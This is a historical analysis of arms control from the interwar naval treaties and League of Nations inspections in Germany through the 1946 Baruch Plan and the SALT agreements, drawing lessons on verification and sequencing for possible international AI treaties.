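The 1968 study concludes that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties. This is roughly right about the number of ships but wrong about their weight. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which entered service in 1931, had a standard displacement of 11,683 tons according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, about 17 per cent over the limit. In August 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged its bow off Spain, and it had to put in at the British base of Gibraltar. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers there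 easily saw that it was too heavy. Naval Gazing considers Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst breach of the tonnage limits.

Attachés could not weigh the cruisers they counted. In the repeated game, sustaining compliance requires a discount factor of at least 0.87 if detection takes five years, compared with 0.5 if it takes one, and this assumes that other states respond to the violation. Britain made no formal complaint about the *Gorizia*, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia. Iklé asked what happens after detection, and in this case nothing did. The limits were due to expire in four months, so a protest would have achieved little.

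Japan ended the system openly. On 29 December 1934 its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hiroshi, gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. In his accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he rejected the ratio system and disclosed that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which none would do. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934). He accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, but argued that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets. The Japanese public, however, had come to see the ratio as a sign that the Western powers regarded them as inferior.

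At the last naval conference, held in London in 1935 and 1936, Japan demanded parity with Britain and the United States and walked out when they refused. The American government had little leverage. A threat to outbuild Japan would have been hard to believe, because American voters liked naval limits so much that the fleet had fallen below its treaty allowance. Britain, which had already made a separate naval agreement with Germany, signed a new treaty with the United States and France in March 1936. It limited the size of ships but not their number, and it had generous escape clauses.

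### A real saving or a fair-weather limit

Naval Gazing (2019) admits that there was extensive cheating but argues that the treaties did not fail, because the great powers scrapped dozens of ships, avoided the cost of many more, and built hardly any capital ships for over a decade. Another view is that the limits lasted only while no major power wanted to overturn the existing order. The 1968 study leans toward this view, finding that naval limits failed when a government put empire ahead of economy. According to Labyrinth Books' description, Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* distinguishes arms control that forms part of a political settlement from arms control that limits only weapons. The Washington agreements were part of a political settlement, and they were vulnerable once Japan rejected that settlement in China and the Pacific.

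Both readings are partly right, but the saving differed between countries. Congress would probably have underfunded the American programme in any case, so the United States gave up less than the list of scrapped ships suggests. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states often promise to do what they would have done anyway. Japan gave up more, since its government had been spending heavily on the race.

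Japan's conduct after 1931 is the best evidence that the limits had some effect of their own. Japan had invaded Manchuria and wanted a larger fleet, yet it did not secretly start a new battleship. It gave notice that it would leave the treaty system, waited two years, and laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the treaties expired. Rivals would have noticed if Japan had started building earlier, and withdrawing openly at least avoided provoking them while Japan was unready. A realist could answer that Japan needed those years to design the ship anyway. Even so, the notice period gave the other navies a warning that a secret breach would not have.

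*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that an enforceable agreement on AI would also need good monitoring. The naval powers managed without inspectors because battleships were large, slow to build and easy to count. Control software has none of these features. A forbidden change to it would be hard to detect, like the extra weight of the *Gorizia*, which Britain discovered only because an accident brought the ship into a British dockyard.

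## The League of Nations and German rearmament

The victors of the First World War imposed arms limits on Germany in 1919 and sent hundreds of officers to check that it complied, whereas the naval powers negotiated their own limits and used no inspectors. The League of Nations, created at the same peace conference, was meant to take over the inspections later and to reduce other countries' armaments as well.

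### The Covenant and its missing members

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, took effect on 10 January 1920. The annotated text in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* shows how little the treaty required of members on arms. In Article 8, members recognised that peace required cutting armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The League's Council, a small body led by the great powers, would draft plans for governments to consider. Limits bound only the governments that adopted them, and those governments then needed the Council's consent to exceed them. Members also promised to exchange full information about their forces, but the Covenant provided no inspectors to verify it.

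If a member went to war without first trying arbitration or a Council inquiry, Article 16 of the League's Covenant treated this as an act of war against all the other members, who undertook to cut off trade and finance with it at once. The Council could recommend military action but could not order it. Article 16 applied only to going to war, so a state could build forbidden weapons for years without triggering it.

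Most League decisions needed the agreement of every member present, but when the League reported on a dispute, the parties' votes did not count. In February 1933 the Assembly, in which all members sat, found against Japan over its seizure of Manchuria even though Japan voted no. In such disputes, an accused great power therefore had less protection than a permanent member of the UN Security Council has today.

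Britain and France were the only great powers that belonged to the League throughout the 1920s and 1930s. The United States never joined, and its 1921 peace treaty with Germany stated that no League action would bind the United States without its consent. The Soviet Union did not join until September 1934. Germany joined in 1926 and gave notice of withdrawal in October 1933, seven months after Japan did.

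### The limits on Germany

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers and abolished conscription. It banned tanks, submarines, poison gas, military aircraft and the general staff, the body that had planned Germany's wars. The navy could keep six old battleships, and no German troops could enter the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium.

British domestic politics did much to shape these terms. France wanted a large occupation force to keep Germany submissive. According to the final volume of the 1968 study by the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, British prime minister David Lloyd George proposed disarming Germany instead because such a force would have required Britain to keep conscription in peacetime.

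The treaty also gave Germany grounds for later complaint. Under the preamble to its military clauses, Germany accepted them to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (HistoryCentral, *Peace Treaty of Versailles*). In June 1919 the Allies wrote that they intended to open negotiations on a general arms reduction. German governments treated this as a promise, but the talks did not begin for more than twelve years.

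### Inspectors with the right to go anywhere

Three Allied commissions, for the army, navy and air force, supervised Germany's disarmament. The clauses printed in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* allowed them to visit any point in Germany as often as they wished, at Germany's expense. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, under the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks.

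Allied inspectors arrived late because the Treaty of Versailles took effect more than six months after Germany signed it. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. The inspectors then had to decide what counted as war material. The 1968 study quotes General Morgan, a British member of the inspection commission, asking whether a field kitchen counted. General Bingham, who ran the armaments branch, found that sporting and military rifles were made with practically the same machinery.

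German liaison officers sometimes failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry. In the autumn of 1922, crowds stoned Allied vehicles in two Bavarian towns. But Bingham considered such incidents abnormal and thought the work generally went smoothly.

By August 1921 the German army was down to 100,000 men, and by 1923, according to Nollet, the Allied commissions had destroyed more material than Germany had owned at the start of the war. In 1924 Bingham reported that inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them, though he would not rule out Germany converting them back in wartime.

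But the inspectors had no power to punish violations. They complained first to the German government, then to a conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris, which could recommend that the Allies occupy more German territory. The Allies could not agree on when to do so. France considered every delay deliberate evasion, while Britain mostly thought the German government was weak but doing its best. At a conference in June 1920, Marshal Foch's military committee proposed a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith", and Lloyd George had the words changed to "lack of goodwill".

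In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Germany then refused to admit French or Belgian arms inspectors, and Britain would not continue without them. As a result, the occupation practically stopped weapons inspections until September 1924.

When the inspectors returned, they made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that the general staff had survived under another name and that the army was training short-term recruits to build up a reserve. In June 1925 the Allies listed thirteen violations. Relations then improved with the Locarno treaties, in which Germany accepted its western borders, and Britain was impatient to end the inspections. The Military Control Commission closed on 31 January 1927, while the Allies and Germany were still settling a dispute over fortresses in the east.

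### Evasion at home and abroad

Much of the evasion involved people and designs, which were easier to hide than guns. Flying clubs kept wartime pilots in practice, and a commercial pilot school linked to Lufthansa apparently trained military pilots as well. In 1922 the arms maker Krupp set up a dummy company in the Netherlands, staffed by Krupp's submarine designers. Boats built to German designs in Spain and Finland later became the models for Hitler's first submarines. German officials maintained that private work abroad did not break the letter of the treaty, and they may have been right about some of it.

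Germany could rearm more freely in the Soviet Union, which was also outside the League at the time. From 1924 the German army ran an airfield at Lipetsk in Russia, where about 120 fighter pilots had trained by 1933. The inspectors' right to go anywhere in Germany did not extend to the airfield.

The 1968 study concludes from captured German documents that the commissions detected every significant evasion. This is probably too generous, because the army signed a preliminary contract in March 1922 for the aircraft firm Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union, and the collaboration became public only in 1926. The study also concedes that treaty violators may not leave documents for historians to find.

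The study is more persuasive on quantities. In February 1927 General Heye told the German cabinet that the army's hidden stocks included 350,000 rifles and 675 guns, but that its ammunition would last for one day of battle. Four years later the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. A force of that size could not have invaded France, so the Allies had largely achieved their main aim, although the evasions preserved Germany's ability to expand the army quickly later.

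After the inspectors left Germany in 1927, the Allies relied on military attachés and spies, who also learned a lot. In his report on 1931, the British attaché in Berlin described wooden anti-tank guns on real steel carriages, which he thought the army could fit with working barrels in a few hours. The historian Berenice Carroll found that rearmament did not speed up significantly after the inspectors left. She suggests this was because the limits were part of German law, many Germans approved of them, and German governments did not want to endanger their foreign policy or risk League sanctions. The limits therefore held fairly well until 1933, even without inspectors in the country.

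### The World Disarmament Conference

The general disarmament talks finally opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932, with about sixty states present, including the United States and the Soviet Union. France had more than 350,000 soldiers in Europe, but it had fewer people and less industry than Germany and expected the balance to turn against it. It therefore wanted security before it disarmed. André Tardieu, its war minister, proposed that states put their bombers, heaviest guns and largest warships at the League's disposal for use against an aggressor. Britain and the United States would not make that commitment. Germany wanted equality, which meant that the others should disarm to its level or let it arm to theirs.

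Britain suggested that states give up only the weapons that were most useful for attack. This seemed to make defence easier everywhere without requiring states to agree on the size of armies, and it could have eased the security dilemma. In April 1932 the conference asked its technical committees to identify the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defences or most threatening to civilians.

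The committees failed because most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. A tank can lead an invasion or help repel one. Delegations also tended to classify the weapons they relied on as defensive. Britain and the United States argued that battleships were defensive, while Germany argued that the weapons the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it were the offensive ones. In June, President Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, bombers and large mobile guns and cutting other land forces by about a third, but neither Britain nor France would accept the whole plan.

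Germany withdrew from the talks that summer and came back after a declaration in December 1932 granted it "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". This wording included both the German demand for equality and the French demand for security, but did not settle which came first. Hitler took office the following month. A British draft of March 1933 would have given France and Germany equal armies in Europe, but France then wanted a trial period of several years before it reduced its own forces. On 14 October Germany left the conference, blaming the "highly armed states" for refusing to disarm, and five days later it gave notice that it would leave the League.

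Germany's complaint was partly justified, since the other powers had cut their land forces only slightly, but it was probably not Hitler's real reason for leaving the conference. The conference's president replied that the plan under discussion provided for equality. Before the end of the year, Hitler had secretly decided to triple the army to 300,000 men.

### The French dossier and open rearmament

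France already knew a good deal about German rearmament. In October 1933 the French general staff estimated that the German army had about 140,000 men. Later estimates for that autumn range from 110,000 to 160,000.

According to the 1968 study, France sent Britain a dossier on German violations on 4 August 1933 and asked for comments, intending to take the matter to the League. Seven weeks later Britain had not acknowledged it, although the British War Office agreed with 90 per cent of the French evidence. In November the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, explained that examining the dossier might hamper the disarmament talks. In December he said instead that the British information came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. In January 1934 the Foreign Office instructed its ambassador to warn France that going to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two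 countries". France apparently dropped the matter.

Britain kept quiet because it hoped for a new treaty that would legalize some of Germany's rearmament. A few months later, the Foreign Office admitted in a memorandum that its officials had been inclined to take the violations for granted.

Hitler was still cautious because he feared that France might occupy the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, if he broke the treaty too openly before the region voted on its future in January 1935. The Saar returned to Germany on 1 March. On 9 March he announced that Germany had an air force, and a week later he brought back conscription and set a target of 36 divisions. The timing suggests that a credible threat of losing the Saar had restrained him, at least from rearming in public. The League Council condemned the breach in April but imposed no penalty.

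Britain then made its own bargain with Germany, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935. It allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of the British Commonwealth's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. The limit for submarines, which Versailles had banned, was 45 per cent, and Germany could exceed it after giving notice and discussing it with Britain. The Admiralty wanted to limit German naval building and to get information about it. Hitler, who wanted to end Germany's isolation and weaken the link between Britain and France, instructed his delegation to discuss nothing else until Britain had accepted the 35 per cent figure.

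The ceiling in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 barely constrained Hitler, because German shipyards would have needed years to reach it anyway. The agreement also legalised two battleships and twelve submarines that he had already authorised. Britain, one of the League's two leading members, had thus agreed to set aside the naval clauses of the Treaty of Versailles two months after the League condemned Germany for repudiating the military ones.

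### Ethiopia and the Geneva Protocol

On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member. Article 16 was written for such cases, and at first the League acted quickly. Within four days Council members found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and on 18 November about fifty states began sanctions. They stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, refused Italian goods, and cut off exports of rubber and several metals.

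The League's members left oil out of their sanctions on Italy, although Italy imported about three-quarters of its energy. One reason was that American companies could have replaced some of the lost supplies. Britain and France also feared that an oil embargo would lead to war with Italy, whose help they wanted against Germany. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, but the plan collapsed after it leaked to the press. The members never imposed an oil embargo. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that one would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, though he may have been exaggerating.

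Italy also used poison gas, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade. States had negotiated the Protocol at a League conference on the arms trade. It bans using poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them, and it provides no inspectors or penalties. Many governments joined on condition that they could use gas against a state that used it first, so in practice the Protocol largely banned only first use. The United States signed it in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

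Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, in 1928. From December 1935 its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians, and the government defended this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The burns were evident without inspectors, and Ethiopia reported the attacks to the League, which added no sanctions in response. Ethiopia's exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, described the gas attacks to the Assembly on 30 June 1936. The League's existing sanctions against Italy ended on 15 July.

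In the Second World War, the European powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the Geneva Protocol does, because the Protocol did not protect Ethiopia, which could not retaliate.

### Too little power, or too little will

The League's lack of power is a common explanation for these failures, and it is partly right. The League had no army, it could not control American oil, and Article 16 did not cover rearmament. After 1927 it also had no inspectors in Germany who could have publicly confirmed secret reports, so the gap Simon cited in his second excuse was real.

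League members could have filled this gap. Article 213 of the Versailles treaty required Germany to admit any investigation that the League Council ordered by majority vote, but the Council never ordered one. Simon's change of explanation within a few weeks also suggests that better evidence would not have persuaded him. For Germany, then, the second view fits the record better, because the leading members knew about the breaches and chose not to use their legal means of exposing them.

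They were probably also strong enough to act, at least until 1936. When German troops entered the Rhineland that March, France still had the stronger army but did not realise by how much. The French had good information about individual German violations, but they used it to produce an inflated estimate of Germany's total strength, counting Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers. In 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men.

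Many British officials thought the Versailles limits unfair and saw no point in risking a war to preserve them, so Britain's choice was not simply negligence. The 1968 study argues that either British accommodation or French compulsion might have worked if the Allies had followed it consistently, but that trying both at once was hopeless. Nobody can test this, and probably no concession would have satisfied Hitler for long. A more generous offer to the governments before him would have had a better chance.

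The study's final volume finds little connection between how closely states monitored a limit and how well others kept to it. Compliance depended more on whether a state had negotiated the limit or had it imposed. The naval treaties support this only in part, because Japan rejected limits it had negotiated at almost the same time as Germany rejected limits imposed on it. But Japan gave two years' notice and waited for it to run out, whereas Germany rearmed in secret until it thought nobody would stop it.

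## The 1946 plan for United Nations control of atomic energy

In January 1946, less than six months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly devoted its first resolution to atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, whereas the League of Nations had tried to reduce weapons that every large state already owned. The United States itself went on to propose the most far-reaching limits. This fits Canfil's argument that a leading state offers early limits only if it expects to lose its lead, because the American government had already said publicly that no country could keep a monopoly.

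The UN General Assembly passed *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) on 24 January by 47 votes to none. The resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the members of the Security Council plus Canada. The Assembly asked the commission to propose ways to share basic science, keep atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic bombs from national arsenals, and protect states that complied from those that cheated. The commission could only make recommendations, and on security matters it answered to the Security Council, where the permanent members had a veto. Its work was to proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next, but the resolution did not specify which country would take the first risk.

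### Why inspection would not be enough

To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee enlisted five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity and river agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the only consultant who had helped to design the bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which appeared in March 1946 and is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

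The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded that inspection alone could not work. A country that makes fuel for reactors has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do with the material. A single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Few good scientists would want a job policing others. An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind, and might not recognise a new kind of factory. Each country would also have a reason to cheat, because it would fear that its rivals were cheating.

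Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence.

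Under the plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would learn little from finding a mine. In the repeated game, the Authority's monopoly shortens k, the time before others notice cheating. It depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants also thought the whole process of making a bomb, from mining onward, was too large to hide.

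The Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own soil. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, still estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plan could not have prevented breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a usable weapon, but it would have given other governments some warning.

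The plan relied on a weak technical assumption, that licensed reactors could run on "denatured" material, which the Authority would have treated so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Public doubts about denaturing led General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, to call a meeting of leading scientists, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the most detailed study of the episode written with AI in mind, state that the kind of denaturing the plan needed is not technically possible. The consultants had expected licensed reactors to supply about half of all atomic power. Without denaturing, the Authority would probably have had to run most of those reactors too, and governments would have had to give up even more control.

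### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that the United States wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) listed offences that included possessing a bomb, seizing a plant belonging to the Authority and wilfully interfering with the Authority's work. Baruch proposed that no Security Council veto should protect a country that broke the agreement. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

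The League of Nations' weak response to German and Italian breaches gave Baruch some grounds for opposing the veto. But the League had failed even though an accused state could not vote down a finding against it, so a voting rule alone would probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been the threat of war. Other governments could make that threat without a Council vote if they could plausibly call it self-defence. Baruch therefore fought over a point that mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union but added little to the plan.

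Acheson's committee had deliberately left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch proposed that the country stop production and dispose of its existing bombs only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. One of the Authority's first tasks, however, would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits.

### Gromyko's reply and the vote

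Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned making or using atomic weapons. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would have destroyed their stocks within three months and passed laws to punish violations within six. Each government would have punished offences in its own territory, and the Security Council veto would have stayed. Gromyko proposed a committee to see that countries kept the agreement but gave few details. According to another press report, *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

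The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin on 7 November for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov asked because the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan for lacking international control. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned him in October that this lack made the Soviet position look weak.

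On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By then, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. This brought the two sides closer on inspection, but Gromyko still rejected any punishment that a permanent member could not veto, and the sides remained divided on when the United States would give up its atomic bombs.

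Winning the vote achieved little, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan a "dead letter" by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. After more than three years of talks, delegates to the UN General Assembly were still arguing over whether atomic weapons could be banned before there was a way to enforce the ban.

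### Who takes the first risk

In July 1946 Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, criticized the plan in a message to Truman, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to disclose both its research and its uranium at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its bombs, factories, bombers and overseas bases.

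A little algebra shows how much trust this required. Suppose one state has to take a risky step first. If the other then does its part, the first state receives R, the reward for mutual restraint. If the other stops, the first state is left with L. If it refuses to begin, the arms race continues and it gets P. Going first makes sense only if p, the chance that the other side will follow through, is high enough:

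p ≥ (P − L)/(R − L)

With the earlier values of R = 3 and P = 1, and with L = 0, the state needs to believe that p is at least 1/3. If the first step could help an enemy destroy the state's weapons programme, L might be −5, and p would have to be at least 0.75.

The Soviet Union had reason to fear that a survey of its mines and plants would help the United States plan an attack. American war planners lacked the information they needed to choose targets, and a survey would have supplied some of it. Several American generals favoured preventing a Soviet bomb by force, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot publicly proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear sites.

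Gromyko's draft would have put the greatest risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before there was any tested way of finding out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States had few bombs to destroy, only 13 even at the end of 1947, and would have kept the knowledge to make more. But American officials relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, which the draft would not have reduced.

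Small steps can make such a bargain easier. If a state loses only 0.1 when a first step fails, L is 0.9 and p need only be about 0.05. Each government can also watch what the other does before it risks more. Vannevar Bush, the US government's senior science adviser, had suggested something like this in November 1945. His plan began with an exchange of basic science, moved on to inspections and ended with converting American bombs to peaceful use.

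Some steps were hard to make small, though. Once a country has revealed where its uranium mines are, it cannot make their location secret again. Barnard and colleagues also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any time during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position. This helped make the plan acceptable in Washington, but the Soviet government objected to exactly this advantage. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs for most of the transition. Halting production when the survey began would have met part of this complaint, and the original report had not ruled it out.

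### Whether a better plan could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how seriously the United States meant its offer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, issued before the second round of US-Soviet arms talks in the 1970s, describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the people who wrote the original report sincerely believed in it. They also think that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for show. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away.

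The evidence that Stalin would have refused is stronger. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was a participant defending an old policy, but his claim fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time. The November cables show that Stalin was willing to endorse inspection in principle, but not that he would have admitted an agency that owned Soviet mines.

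Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Agreement would probably have required a change of that size. A plan that avoided the dispute over the veto and halted American production early would have been fairer and a better test of Soviet intentions, but it would still have required Stalin to stop building a bomb that his main rival already had.

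### The plan in writing on AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) take the 1946 plan's idea of international control as a model, but acknowledge how much sovereignty states would have to surrender. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) treat the plan as a warning. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed likely to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

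Other writers take the failure as a reason to propose more limited controls. Chesterman calls the plan utopian and bases his own proposal for an AI agency on the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay about superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. These arguments show that governments are more likely to accept partial measures, but not that such measures would be enough.

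The sequencing problem also applies to AI. A government that lets foreigners examine its most advanced models or its military software cannot make them forget what they learn, just as the Soviet Union could not have taken back a map of its mines. A state that is behind would also want to open its laboratories only after the leader had stopped, while the leader would want to see those laboratories before stopping.

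The idea of an unmistakable danger signal applies poorly to AI. Some of the writers Hatz reviews regard specialised AI chips as a scarce input comparable to uranium. But there was almost no civilian atomic industry in 1946, so an international authority could have claimed the whole field before companies depended on it. Private companies now lead AI development and use the technology throughout the economy. Inspectors who found a large stock of chips could therefore infer little about what its owner intended, and would again have to judge purposes, which the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful.

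For AI-controlled nuclear weapons, the closest equivalent to the 1946 rule would be a ban on any AI in the launch system, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors could then ignore a state's intentions, but they would need access to its nuclear command and control, which states guard at least as closely as Stalin guarded Soviet mines. The Baruch Plan would have avoided this problem because no country would have had nuclear weapons.

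## American and Russian nuclear treaties, 1972 to 2026

After the 1946 plan failed, years of disarmament talks at the United Nations and in Geneva produced no cap on either superpower's arsenal. Washington and Moscow eventually set caps in treaties that they negotiated with each other and verified with their own satellites and inspectors.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to direct talks

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, helped slow the crisis, but President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev ended it by exchanging letters. Khrushchev agreed that UN inspectors could confirm that the missiles had been removed. Fidel Castro would not let the inspectors into Cuba, so the United States used ships and aircraft to count the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters.

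The letters had taken hours to encode, send and translate, so in 1963 the two governments set up a "hotline" between their capitals. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) groups it with later agreements meant to prevent an accidental war. In one of these, the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, both sides promised to make every effort to avert the risk of nuclear war (Woolf, *Four options for arms control after New START*, 2026). Such confidence-building measures make misjudgement less likely but do not remove any weapons.

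The two powers agreed to limit the weapons themselves only after the Soviet Union caught up. By the late 1960s it had roughly matched the American long-range force and begun to build missile defences, so each side could expect the other to keep building more. The UN could contribute little to such a bargain. Both powers could veto any Security Council decision, and together they owned all but a few per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, so no other state had anything comparable to trade. Other governments got only a promise, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith.

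### Counting launchers from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each country defend only two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Limiting defenses can discourage a buildup of offensive missiles, because if one country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival will build more to get through. A partial defense also works better against the few missiles that survive a surprise attack than against a full attack, so a rival may see it as preparation to strike first.

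The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. American negotiators could accept the smaller number because the freeze left out bombers and warheads, and the United States was ahead in both.

Both agreements relied on each country's own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, instead of inspectors. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Because the satellites were already overhead, the agreements exposed nothing new, which avoided the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn more than they came to check.

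Satellites could monitor launchers because they could find a silo before it was finished. The same was true of the huge radars used in missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied for years that it had broken the treaty. The United States eventually said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations by then anyway, but few cases come closer to a great power giving up a forbidden system because a rival had seen it.

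### How forces grew under SALT

Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried under its nose cone. During the talks, both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send warheads to different targets. The United States proposed a ban with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. The United States, which was ahead in testing, rejected a Soviet proposal for a ban that still permitted test flights. It deployed its first MIRVs in 1970.

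Some arithmetic shows what this did to a freeze on launchers. By the late 1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles with about ten each:

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610 warheads on 1,046 launchers

With one warhead per missile, the same launchers would have carried 1,046. Putting several warheads on each missile was legal, and the Soviet Union began doing it too a few years later. Its 308 largest missiles alone could carry about 3,000 warheads.

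MIRVs also made it more dangerous to wait in a crisis. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys. One missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos, and if each silo holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker uses ten warheads to destroy 50. A government that fears such an attack has reason to launch as soon as its sensors report one, which leaves people less time to decide. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about MIRVs in 1969 and 1970.

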